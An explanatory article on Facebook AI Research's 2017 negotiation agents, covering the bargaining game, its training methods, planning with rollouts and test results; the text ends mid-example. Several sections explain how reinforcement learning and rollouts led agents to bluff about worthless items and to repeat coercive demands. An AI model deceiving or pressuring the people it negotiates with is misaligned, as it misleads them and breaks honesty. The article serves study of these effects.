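# Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents: training, drift from English, and the question of learned deception

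## The bargaining game and the human dialogues behind it

Deal or No Deal is a bargaining game that Facebook AI Research (FAIR) created in 2017 to test whether a computer program could learn to negotiate in ordinary English. Two players see the same small set of books, hats and balls. Each knows what the items are worth to themselves but not to the other player, and they chat until they agree on who takes what. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected several thousand of these conversations between people and used them to train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. The researchers then had the trained agents bargain with one another and with people.

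The work became famous for two findings. Some agents asked for items that were worth nothing to them and later gave those items up as if making a concession, which the researchers described as learning to deceive. When the researchers let both agents in a practice conversation keep learning, the agents' messages moved away from human language.

### Why negotiation

In 2017 most dialogue systems either handled simple errands, such as booking a restaurant table, or made small talk. In an errand, the system and the customer want the same outcome, and the conversation amounts to filling in a form. Small talk is very hard to grade because almost any remark has many reasonable replies.

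Negotiation avoids both problems. It requires language and strategy, because a player has to work out what the other side wants, decide what to ask for and put the request into words. It ends with a split of the goods, so anyone can add up each side's points. In the talk slides *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues placed negotiation between full cooperation and pure conflict, and noted that players have a reason to hold information back. They listed bluffing and deceit, along with proposals and counter-offers, among the things a negotiator has to deal with.

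Two years earlier, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015) had made much the same case for animated characters that talk with people, in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*. They pointed out that negotiators break the usual norms of cooperative conversation by hedging, obscuring their preferences or lying about them. Dishonest talk was therefore already known to be part of the problem when FAIR took it up, and was part of what made it interesting.

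### Negotiating programs before 2017

Earlier programs that bargained in natural language translated between sentences and hand-made symbols. *NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014), for example, describes an agent that plays a job candidate discussing terms with an employer. Its 58 hand-written "dialogue acts" are labels for the moves a speaker can make. If the employer accepted the salary on condition of a ten-hour day, one component turned the sentence into two labels, roughly "accept: salary" and "offer: hours, 10". A separate strategy program chose the reply, also as labels, and a third component turned those labels into a sentence.

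This arrangement keeps the reasoning easy to inspect, but much of a message's meaning can be lost when it is converted into labels. In NegoChat's games with people, the component that read the employer's messages got the labels exactly right for 56% of the sentences it was meant to handle. Some offers had no label. Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues* that their similar scheme could not express the offer of a company car in return for either longer hours or a smaller pension. Their corpus contained 105 dialogues, and two annotators had to label every human sentence in it. They believed it was the first publicly released negotiation corpus.

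Researchers had also applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to negotiation before FAIR did. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015) used it to train a trading agent that won 53% of its games against three automated opponents. An agent that had learned from a corpus of dialogues won 27%, barely above the 25% expected for each of four equal players. That work was about choosing moves, however, and according to *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), most past work in the field either left out natural language or relied on canned responses.

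FAIR adapted its game from the task in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015). In that task, two players divided the contents of a storage locker: one painting, two lamps and three crates of records. Each player had a private table of payoffs, which were converted into lottery tickets for a $100 prize. The researchers recorded 89 pairs of people bargaining face to face and 30 sessions in which a person bargained with an animated character controlled by two hidden operators. They transcribed the 11,745 stretches of speech from the face-to-face sessions and annotated their meaning by hand.

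FAIR kept the division problem and the private payoffs but dropped the speech, the animated body and the annotation. Its networks received only the text of a conversation, the player's own values and the final split. They had to learn any link between a phrase like "you can have the rest" and its consequences from examples. This made data cheap to gather, but it also meant that no intermediate label recorded what an agent was "trying" to do with a message, which matters a great deal when judging whether the message was a lie.

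### The rules

Each scenario begins with a pool of five to seven items of three types: books, hats and balls. Both players see the pool. Each also receives a private value function, a list of the points that one book, one hat and one ball are worth to that player. A computer draws the values at random under three constraints:

- The whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player.
- Every item is worth something to at least one player.
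- Some items are worth something to both.

Because of the last constraint, the two players can never both score 10: there is always something that both of them want.

The players take turns either writing a message, in any words they like, or declaring that they have a deal. Once one declares a deal, both separately enter the split they believe they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of their own share; otherwise both score 0. After 10 turns, the players may also end the negotiation without a deal. This is called a walkaway, and both score 0.

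In many bargaining exercises, each side has an outside offer it can take if talks fail, and the strength of that offer determines how stubborn it can be. FAIR set the value of failed talks to zero for everyone, so walking away never scores more than making a deal. A player who cares only about points should accept a split worth a single point over no deal, but real people often did not.

The rules also include no check on whether messages are true. Players can claim to need hats that are worth nothing to them, and the score depends only on the final split.

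### One division worked by hand

The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a public library of machine-learning data and models, includes a scenario in which two pairs of people reached different outcomes. The pool holds two books, two hats and three balls. Player A gets 2 points for each book, 0 for each hat and 2 for each ball. Player B gets 2 for each book, 3 for each hat and 0 for each ball. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player.

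In one conversation, A asked for two balls and two books, and B agreed to take the rest. A scored 8 points. B scored 6 from the two hats and also got the last ball, which was worth nothing to B but 2 points to A. The deal was wasteful because giving A that ball would have raised A's score to 10 without lowering B's.

In the other conversation, B asked for both hats and one book, which left A with one book and all three balls. Each scored 8. Economists call this split Pareto optimal because no change to it would help one player without hurting the other.

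| Player A takes | Player B takes | A's points | B's points | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 books, 2 balls | 2 hats, 1 ball | 8 | 6 | No |
| 2 books, 3 balls | 2 hats | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 book, 3 balls | 1 book, 2 hats | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 balls | 2 books, 2 hats | 6 | 10 | Yes |

There are 36 ways to divide this pool, and only the three marked "Yes" are Pareto optimal. In all three, A gets the balls and B gets the hats, so only the books are really in contention. Pareto optimality is a test for waste, not fairness, so a score of 10 to 6 passes just as 8 to 8 does.

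The scenario also shows how a bluff can help a player. Suppose B pretends to want the balls, which are worth nothing to B. B can then "give them up" in return for both books and finish with 10 points instead of 8. Gratch and colleagues had described this opportunity in their version of the task, where the painting was worthless to one side. That player could claim to value the painting, then concede it in exchange for something they did want. FAIR's random values create the same opportunity whenever an item is worth 0 to one player and more than 0 to the other.

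### The human dialogues

FAIR recruited its players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small online tasks. Workers had to be in the United States, have completed at least 5,000 tasks, and have a 95% approval rate. They earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. They produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, so a typical scenario went to two or three pairs. The researchers set aside 252 scenarios to test the agents on pools and values they had not trained on.

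| What Lewis and colleagues measured | Human pairs |
|---|---|
| Average turns per dialogue | 6.6 |
| Average words per turn | 7.6 |
| Dialogues ending in agreement | 80.1% |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.0 |
| Agreed deals that were Pareto optimal | 76.9% |

The conversations are short, at about 50 words each. The average score of 6.0 probably includes failed negotiations as zeros, in which case people who reached a deal averaged about 7.5 points. In nearly a quarter of the agreed deals, one person could have scored more without the other scoring less.

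One dialogue in five ended without agreement, which is harder to explain if players simply maximise points. In one of the conversations on Hugging Face, the pool was a book, two hats and two balls, and both players badly wanted the book. One offered to give it up in return for everything else, which would have given each player 6 points. The other held out for a hat as well. A few messages later they agreed on "no deal" and both got nothing. Pride, irritation or a sense of fairness can outweigh a few points, especially when the points are worth at most five cents. An agent that expects its partner to take any positive offer will misjudge people like this.

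People also sometimes asked for things they had no use for. In another published dialogue, a player who valued the book at 3, the hats at 0 and the ball at 7 opened by asking for the ball and two hats. The partner, who valued hats highly, refused and offered the ball and the book instead. The first player accepted and scored the maximum of 10, and the partner scored 9. The sample conversation in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator* opens with a player saying they love basketball and reading, although books were worth nothing to that player.

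A reader can't tell from a transcript whether either player meant to mislead, or from two dialogues out of thousands how common the habit was. Lewis and colleagues thought their human players were generally honest. But the human data did contain the move that later drew so much attention when agents made it, so the agents had not necessarily invented it.

The conversations are also narrow. He et al. counted 2,719 different words in the collection, against 13,928 in a set of similar size they gathered by having people haggle over items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They wrote that most messages in games of this kind are direct offers, with little of the questioning and persuasion that real bargaining involves. A player dividing hats and balls has almost nothing to misrepresent except their own preferences, whereas a Craigslist seller can exaggerate the condition of a television.

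### Four terms from machine learning

FAIR's agents learned in two stages. The first was imitation learning, in which training on human dialogues adjusted the network so that, at each point, the words a person actually wrote became more probable. Facebook's announcement described the model as trying to guess what a human would say in that situation. This stage did not reward winning. If people in the data tended to accept an offer at a certain point, the network would tend to accept there too, whether or not the offer was good.

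The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the agent on its score. The agent plays a whole negotiation and receives a reward based on the points it earned, and training then makes the choices from successful games more likely. Nobody marks individual sentences as good or bad, so a blunt demand, a polite compromise and a misleading request all become more or less likely depending on how the games that contained them turned out.

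Learning by trial and error takes thousands of games, far more than is practical to play against paid volunteers. Agents are therefore usually trained through self-play, in which the agent practises against another copy of the model. This is faster and costs less, but the agent learns what works on the copy, and people may respond differently.

A score in points also doesn't measure whether an agent still writes like a person, so the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 6 means that predicting the next word is about as hard for the model as picking among six equally likely candidates. Lower perplexity is closer to human usage. The measure does not separate style from strategy, though, because an agent that has learned to refuse where most people would accept will also predict their messages less well, even if its own English is good.

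## How the agents were trained and how they planned

FAIR built its negotiating agents in three steps. First, a neural network learned to imitate the human players, which produced the imitation model. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a copy of that network to score more points, which produced the RL agent. The third step added a planning method that the researchers called dialogue rollouts. The agent simulated how the conversation might end after each of several candidate messages, then sent the one with the best expected score.

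Rollouts don't change the network, so they work with either version. Lewis and colleagues therefore compared four agents: the imitation model and the RL agent, each with and without rollouts.

In all four, a single system reads the messages, chooses a response and writes it, without the hand-made labels used by programs such as NegoChat. Researchers call this end-to-end learning because training runs from the raw text to the final split.

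### Imitating the human players

Each human conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the players had three books, two hats and one ball to divide. Player 1 asked for the books and hats and offered Player 2 the ball. Player 2 wanted a book as well, and Player 1 agreed. Player 1 scored 8 points and Player 2 scored 4.

To prepare a dialogue for the network, the researchers joined its messages into one sequence of words. A marker before each message showed whether the player had written it or read it. The two examples made from each dialogue contain the same words with opposite markers, and each includes only one player's values.

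| | Player 1's example | Player 2's example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals (count and value of books, hats, balls) | 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Demand for the books and hats | Written | Read |
| Request for one book | Read | Written |
| Final split (own books, hats, balls, then the partner's) | 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 |

Each agent received only the six goal numbers before the dialogue started. The data also included the partner's values, which the Hugging Face copy stores in a separate field beside each dialogue. FAIR did not give these to the network because a human player would not have seen them either.

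The network consists mainly of four gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. Learned "gates" control how much of the old summary survives each update. One GRU reads the six goal numbers and produces a summary of 64 numbers. Another, with a summary of 128 numbers, works through the conversation word by word. At every step it receives the previous word and the summary of the goals. The researchers repeated the goals to help the network learn how language depends on them. From the running summary, the network computes a probability for every word that could come next.

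The other two GRUs are used at the end of the game, when the agent has to enter a split. The agent has no built-in rule that "you get the ball" means one ball for the partner. The two GRUs read the finished conversation, one forwards and one backwards. An attention mechanism, which gives some words more weight than others, combines their outputs for a classifier that predicts the six numbers of the split. The program considers only splits that give every item to exactly one player, and picks the most probable. Three books, two hats and one ball can be split in only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so the program can easily check them all.

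Training adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how badly it predicted the human data:

loss = − Σ log p(word | earlier words, goals) − α × Σ log p(split number | whole conversation, goals)

p is the probability that the network gave to what the people wrote or chose, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up over all the examples. If the network gave the correct next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.1 about 2.3. The part after the second minus sign measures the loss on the split in the same way. The researchers set α to 0.5, so an error in a split number counts half as much as an equally bad error in a word. They left out the splits of pairs who had entered conflicting deals and replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a general "unknown" word.

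This formula doesn't include points, so Player 2's example, which ended with 4 points, influences the network as much as Player 1's, which ended with 8.

The word part of the loss covers the whole conversation, including the messages that the player only read. In a live game the agent writes only its own side, but learning to predict both speakers also lets the network continue a conversation by itself. Rollouts depend on this ability, because the network has to write a message, then a likely reply, and so on until the imagined players reach a deal.

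In a live game, the agent writes by sampling, drawing each word at random according to the network's probabilities. FAIR sharpened these probabilities by doubling the scores from which the network calculates them, so a word that was twice as likely as another became four times as likely. This kept the agent closer to the most common phrasings and reduced odd choices.

The resulting model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In the talk slides, Lewis and colleagues showed it cheerfully agreeing when its partner proposed to take everything.

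Two features of the data help to explain why the model trained by imitation agreed too easily. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, pointed out that about 80% of the human conversations end in agreement, so a model that copies them tends to agree however poor the deal is. Lewis and colleagues noted that there are also fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. For example, if people in some situation accept 40% of the time, nearly always with "deal" or "ok", and spread the other 60% over thirty different counter-offers, each counter-offer is far less likely than "deal". A model that favours the likeliest wording will then accept more often than people do.

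### Reinforcement learning against a frozen partner

To make a tougher negotiator, FAIR had two copies of the imitation model negotiate with each other. It trained only one and kept the other's parameters fixed, because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned.

In each practice game, the two copies received the same pool and different private values. The learning agent wrote a message, the frozen partner replied, and they continued until one signalled a deal. Both then entered a split, and the learning agent's score under the usual rules became its reward.

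That leaves the problem of turning one score into changes to dozens of word choices. FAIR used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each game, it gives every word that the learning agent wrote a weight:

weight = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

In this formula, r is the agent's score in the game and μ is a running average of its scores. T is the length of the conversation and t is the position of the word, so T − t is the number of steps from that word to the end. The discount factor γ, which FAIR set to 0.95, shrinks the weight by 5% for each step.

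Suppose the agent scores 8 when its running average is 5.4. The last word gets a weight of 8 − 5.4 = 2.6. A word ten steps earlier gets 0.95¹⁰ × 2.6, or about 1.56. The table also shows two lower-scoring games with the same running average.

| Score in the game | Weight of the last word | Ten steps earlier | Forty steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.60 | +1.56 | +0.33 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
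| 0 (no valid deal) | −5.40 | −3.23 | −0.69 |

A positive weight makes the word more probable in similar situations, and a negative weight makes it less probable. Imitation learning uses a closely related calculation, in which every word a person wrote has a weight of 1. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own words, raising them strongly after a very good game and lowering them after a bad one.

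Scores in this game are never negative, so without subtracting the average, an agent that got a single point would become more likely to repeat everything it had written. With the subtraction, this happens only when the agent scores above its average. The researchers also noted that the subtraction makes the learning signal less noisy.

The signal is still crude, because the agent's words in a game are either all reinforced or all discouraged. The method needs many games to separate the useful words from the rest. Updates to words that appear equally often in good and bad games roughly cancel, while phrases that tend to raise the score become more likely.

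The discount also gives later words more weight than earlier ones. In the 8-point example, the first word of a 50-word conversation, the usual length among the human players, would get a weight of about 0.2, compared with 2.6 for the last word. When an agent bluffs successfully by requesting an item early and conceding it late, training therefore reinforces the concession much more strongly than the request.

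To preserve the agent's English, FAIR kept training it to imitate human dialogue during the reinforcement learning stage. After every four reinforcement learning updates, the agent made one update on a batch of 16 human examples. The stage used 4,086 simulated conversations. Assuming one update per conversation, the agent would have made about 1,020 imitation updates and seen some 16,000 human examples, about one and a half times the training set listed on Hugging Face. This was fairly short compared with the original imitation stage, which went through the training data 30 times. In their slides, Lewis and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the size of each update.

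A bigger limitation was that the agent practiced against a model that agreed too easily, so it could learn only what worked on that model. Chawla and colleagues, who trained their own agents with FAIR's method, argue that this setup cannot teach the value of compromise. A failed deal carries the heaviest penalty in the table above, but an agent whose partner hardly ever refuses has little chance to learn from that penalty.

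"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" gives an example from a game with two books, one hat and three balls. The RL agent valued each book at 1, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. The imitation model valued the books at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. The RL agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The imitation model offered the balls and one book, keeping the hat. When the RL agent repeated that it would take the balls and the hat, the imitation model accepted. The RL agent scored 8, and the imitation model, left with only the books, scored 0.

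The RL agent gained nothing from being so harsh. If it had taken only the two books and three balls, it would still have scored 8, and its partner would have scored 7 from the hat. The reward counts only the agent's own points, so REINFORCE treats an 8–0 result and an 8–7 result identically. This partner accepted the harsh deal, but a person might walk away from it, which would be a very good reason to prefer the generous one. That situation rarely comes up in training.

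Chawla and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often such deals happen. Their argument depends on the reward formula and the agreement rate in the human data, both of which were part of FAIR's original design.

### Planning with rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent before the game, while rollouts help it choose each message during the game. Even the imitation model, which was never trained to win points, can use rollouts to pick messages that are likely to lead to a high score.

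Lewis and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The agent samples 10 candidate messages from its network.
2. For each candidate, the network writes out the rest of the conversation 5 times. It writes both players' messages, and the random sampling makes the continuations differ.
3. At the end of each simulated conversation, the classifier predicts the split, and the program adds up the points that the agent would get.
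4. The program multiplies those points by the probability that the classifier gave to the split.
5. The program averages the 5 results for each candidate, and the agent sends the message with the highest average.

The agent runs 50 simulated endings before each message. In the paper's example, the partner has offered the agent one book and wants to keep everything else. One candidate reply accepts with thanks, and both simulated endings leave the agent with 1 point. The other refuses and demands all three hats. In one simulation the partner gives in and the agent scores 9; in another the partner offers two hats and the agent scores 6. The refusal has the higher average, 7.5 points, so the agent sends it.

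That illustration leaves out the multiplication in step 4, which the next example includes. Its messages and numbers are invented, and it uses three endings per candidate instead of five to keep the sums short. The agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. Candidate A asks for the book alone, and candidate B asks for the book and the hat.

| Candidate | Simulated ending | Agent's points | Probability of the predicted split | Points × probability |
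|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gets the book | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| A | Gets the book | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| A | Gets the book | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| B | Gets the book and the hat | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| B | Gets the book and the hat | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| B | Gets only the hat | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Candidate A averages 5.4. Candidate B averages (8.0 + 6.0 + 3.6) ÷ 3, or about 5.87, so the agent sends B.

The probabilities in the table measure how confident the classifier is about which split the two players agreed on. They do not measure how likely the partner is to accept, because the simulated replies already cover that. In one of B's three endings, for example, the partner kept the book. The classifier's confidence matters because both players score 0 if they enter different splits. A conversation that ends with "ok, that works" after two conflicting proposals could leave the players with different ideas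 of the deal, so multiplying by the probability lowers its score. In the example, this reduces B's average from 8 to 5.87 and A's from 6 to 5.4.

With so few simulations, chance also affects which message the agent sends. If B's second ending had been another hat-only deal, worth 4 points with a probability of 0.9, B's average would have dropped to about 5.07 and the agent would have sent A. Five endings give a steadier estimate than three, but the estimate is still rough.

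The idea came from game-playing programs. Lewis and colleagues compared their mix of imitation, reinforcement learning and simulation to AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. Conversation offers far more possible moves than a board game, so FAIR's agent samples only a handful of candidates. To simulate the partner, it samples replies that people would be likely to give, whereas a stronger planner might search for the partner's best reply. It also simply samples its own later messages in the simulation, although in the real negotiation it would plan each of them with fresh rollouts.

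The choice of candidates also limits the method. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, observed that several samples from a model often express the same intention in different words. If all ten candidates are polite ways of asking for the book, choosing among them makes little difference to the result. Their redesign, presented at a conference in 2018, first picks several distinct meanings and then puts them into words.

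Planning can also make dishonest messages more likely. Lewis and colleagues expected a deceptive message to have a low probability under the imitation model, because the people in the data were generally honest, but thought that it could still earn a high reward. The imitation model alone would seldom send such a message, but an agent using rollouts can choose it if it appears among the ten candidates and scores highest in the simulations. Reinforcement learning can make deceptive messages appear among the candidates more often if they led to high rewards in practice games, so the two methods can reinforce each other in the RL+rollouts agent.

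### Where the simulated replies come from

The practice games and the rollouts both involve an artificial partner, but the partners work differently. In a practice game, the partner is a separate copy of the model with its own private values. If the partner values the hat at 7, that number is part of its input and can affect its replies.

In a rollout, the agent's own network generates both the agent's messages and the simulated partner's, without using a second copy. The network has the agent's values but not the partner's. In the invented example, it generates the simulated partner's replies using the agent's values of 6 for the book, 4 for the hat and 0 for the balls.

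During imitation, the network learned to predict what people wrote to a player with given values, and it produces the partner's messages the same way in a rollout. Markers distinguish written messages from read ones, which prevents the agent from simulating a partner who wants the same things it does.

The agent's own values also give clues about the partner's. Every item in the game is worth something to at least one player, so if the balls are worth 0 to the agent, they must be worth something to the partner. A network trained on thousands of conversations can learn that partners in this position often ask for the balls. The conversation so far gives further clues. In Facebook's announcement, Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a player who says they want the ball and so presumably values it highly.

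No part of the design explicitly represents what the partner values or believes. The agent keeps no list of estimates, such as that a hat is probably worth 7 points to the partner. The loss has no term for predicting the partner's values, even though the dataset contained them and FAIR could have trained the network to predict them. The agent also keeps no record of what the partner believes about the agent's own values, which is what a bluff is supposed to change.

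The announcement described chatbots that build "mental models of their interlocutors". If FAIR's agents had mental models like these, they were implicit in the running summary of 128 numbers. Information about what the partner wants would help the network predict the partner's next words, so the network may well have learned to encode it during training. But the design doesn't require this, and the information would be hard to locate because, as Yarats and Lewis put it, language and strategy are "entangled" in the internal state of such networks.

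An agent using rollouts can choose a bluff by comparing expected scores, without estimating what the partner will believe. Suppose that in the human data, players who ask for the books and later give them up tend to get the hats in return. The network can reproduce that sequence in its simulations. Asking for books that are worthless to the agent then leads to simulated endings with more hats, which raises the request's average score, so the agent sends it.

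Some later systems model the partner explicitly. In *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict, from an unfinished negotiation, how the other side ranks the issues by importance. Researchers can check a predicted ranking, such as "hats first, then books, then balls", against the partner's actual values.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, used an estimate of the partner to choose moves. In their task, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item. One version of their system estimates from the conversation what type of negotiator the partner is, such as cooperative or aggressive, predicts how that type would respond to each possible move, and favours the moves with the best expected results. This version completed about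 20% more deals than one trained with reinforcement learning alone when both faced a mixed group of opponents.

Yang and colleagues also built a version that predicts the partner's response directly from the conversation, without first estimating personality. This is closer to FAIR's approach, which doesn't estimate personality either. However, FAIR's rollouts continue to the end of the negotiation, while Yang and colleagues' system looks only one step ahead.

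## What the 2017 tests showed

Lewis and colleagues tested all four agents against the imitation model and against people on Mechanical Turk, using 252 scenarios held back from training. The RL+rollouts agent scored about twice as many points as the imitation model and nearly always reached a deal. Against people, it scored slightly more than its partners, but more than two in five of its negotiations ended without a deal, and it earned no more points than the imitation model did against people.

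### How FAIR scored the negotiations

The researchers told participants that their partners were other people, and few seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. In its announcement, Facebook took this as a sign that the agents could hold fluent conversations in English about the game. That seems fair, but people who expect a human partner and exchange only a few short messages have little reason to suspect a machine.

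FAIR reported two average scores, one for all dialogues, with failed negotiations counted as 0 points, and one for only the dialogues that ended in a deal. The agreement rate is the share of dialogues in which both sides entered the same split. A negotiation could fail because one side walked away or because the two sides' entries conflicted, and FAIR didn't separate these cases. The distinction can matter, because when Chawla and colleagues ran their own tests with people, the final entries conflicted in nearly 30% of cases even though the two sides had not really disagreed. Conflicting entries can't have been that common in FAIR's tests of the imitation model, where only 23.5% of dialogues with people failed for any reason.

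In the table, the agent's score comes before its partner's.

| Agent | Partner | Score, all dialogues | Score, agreed deals | Agreed | Agreed deals that were Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | Imitation model | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| RL agent | Imitation model | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Imitation model with rollouts | Imitation model | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
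| RL+rollouts agent | Imitation model | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| Imitation model | People | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| RL agent | People | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Imitation model with rollouts | People | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| RL+rollouts agent | People | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

### Results against the imitation model

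Compared with the imitation model, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered its partner's by 1.3, so most of the gain came out of the partner's share. Planning with rollouts raised the agent's score by 1.9 points and lowered the partner's by only 0.4. Planning seems to have found less wasteful divisions, whereas reinforcement learning mostly taught the agent to take more.

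Two imitation models together earned 10.9 points per dialogue. The combined total rose to 11.3 with the reinforcement learning agent, 12.4 with rollouts and 12.5 with both methods. Adding reinforcement learning to rollouts therefore barely raised the total, but it moved about a point from the partner to the agent.

Lewis and colleagues compared these results with the human dialogues and concluded that an agent trained to maximise reward can outperform one that only imitates people. The RL+rollouts agent beat the human pairs' average score of 6.0 and their agreement rate of 80.1%, but it was bargaining with the compliant imitation model rather than with people.

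### Results against people

Every agent scored lower against people than against the imitation model, and the ranking changed. Against people, the imitation model with rollouts came first with 5.2 points, followed by the plain imitation model with 4.7, the RL+rollouts agent with 4.6 and the RL agent with 4.3.

Reinforcement learning (RL) lowered the agent's average score with people from 4.7 to 4.3 without rollouts, and from 5.2 to 4.6 with them. Yet the paper's introduction claims that agents trained with RL outperformed their supervised counterparts in negotiations with people. This is true only of the dialogues that ended in a deal, where the RL agent averaged 6.4 points and the supervised agent 6.2. The RL agent's average over all dialogues was lower because it failed to reach a deal more often.

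Averaging only over agreed deals inflates the score of any agent that drives partners away. An agent that demands everything and finds one partner in twenty willing to accept would score a perfect 10 points per deal, but 0.5 per dialogue. The RL+rollouts agent was far less extreme, but the gap between its 8.0 points per deal and 4.6 per dialogue is the widest of the four agents.

Most of the agent's decline against people came from failed negotiations. At 8.0 points per deal and the 94.4% agreement rate it had with the imitation model, it would have averaged about 7.6. Somewhat worse deals therefore explain about 0.7 points of the fall from 8.3 to 4.6, and failed negotiations explain the other 3.

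The failures also lowered the human partners' scores. The next table shows the two sides' combined scores. Its last column shows the proportion of all dialogues that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, calculated by multiplying the agreement rate by the share of deals that were Pareto optimal.

| Agent negotiating with people | Both players' points per dialogue | Both players' points per agreed deal | Dialogues ending in a Pareto optimal deal |
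|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 10.5 | 13.8 | 51% |
| RL agent | 9.3 | 13.9 | 47% |
| Imitation model with rollouts | 10.6 | 14.5 | 56% |
| RL+rollouts agent | 8.8 | 15.1 | 47% |

The RL+rollouts agent produced the best deals but the lowest total. Human pairs probably earned a combined total of about 12 points per dialogue, and 62% of their dialogues ended in an efficient deal.

The average of 15.1 points per agreed deal is suspiciously high. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) rebuilt the game and calculated that two players who always found the best joint division would average 15 points between them. The RL+rollouts agent and its partners scored slightly more than that even though 17.6% of their deals were wasteful. FAIR's scenarios may have been a little more generous than the rebuilt ones. The agreed deals also probably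 came disproportionately from easy scenarios, where the players wanted different things and could both score highly. When both wanted the same items, a stubborn agent was more likely to end up with no deal.

### Why people refused

Lewis and colleagues attributed the lost deals to the agents' aggressive tactics. Agents that were trained for reward or that planned with rollouts tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. This worked against the imitation model, which usually accepted, but people often preferred no deal, which scored 0 points, to giving in.

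One conversation in the talk slides by Lewis and colleagues shows this. The agent said it would take the balls and the hat. Its human partner offered the hat and the book, then asked for at least two balls and the book, then asked whether the agent was reading the messages at all. The agent sent the same sentence four times in total, and the person ended the conversation with "No deal".

Repeating a demand was a reasonable response to the partner the agent had trained with. Suppose an agent can take 6 points for certain, or hold out for 8 and risk getting nothing. Holding out gives a higher average score if the partner gives in more than 75% of the time. The artificial partners in training and in rollouts gave in more readily than people do, so the agent overestimated its chance of success. This error lowered its score with people. The RL+rollouts agent earned 0.9 points more per deal than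 the imitation model with rollouts, but it reached agreement in 57.2% of negotiations and would have needed about 65% to match that model's overall average of 5.2 points.

Yarats and Lewis later called the repeated demand an "extortion tactic". They found that an agent trained with the 2017 method repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues.

Human pride is only part of the explanation, because agents that bargain hard also fail to agree with each other. *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) used FAIR's agents as baselines for a new system. Two RL+rollouts agents agreed in only 67.5% of their dialogues with each other, compared with 94.4% when one negotiated with the imitation model.

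The same study also tested the RL+rollouts agent with people. The agent averaged 4.5 points over all dialogues and 7.8 over agreed ones, close to FAIR's 4.6 and 8.0. Its partners' averages of 5.2 and 7.1 are harder to accept. Both players get 0 when talks fail, so the agent's averages imply an agreement rate of about 58% and its partners' imply about 73%, but the two rates should match because they describe the same dialogues. Zhang and colleagues suggested that talks with people also failed because the conversations grew so long that the agent hit a length limit before reaching a deal.

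The way FAIR paid its participants may have made it easier for them to refuse a deal. If FAIR kept the terms it had used for the human dialogues, with a bonus only for a maximum score, a person who could no longer get all 10 points earned the same from no deal as from a poor one, though the instructions did ask players to try hard for points. Liao and colleagues paid their participants $0.20 per point, so turning down even a bad offer cost them money. FAIR's participants also believed that the partner repeating itself was a person, and they might have put up with more from a program.

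### A hard bargain and a compromise

The agent's firmness was sometimes useful. In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues printed as an example of stubborn negotiating, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The RL+rollouts agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. Its human partner valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2.

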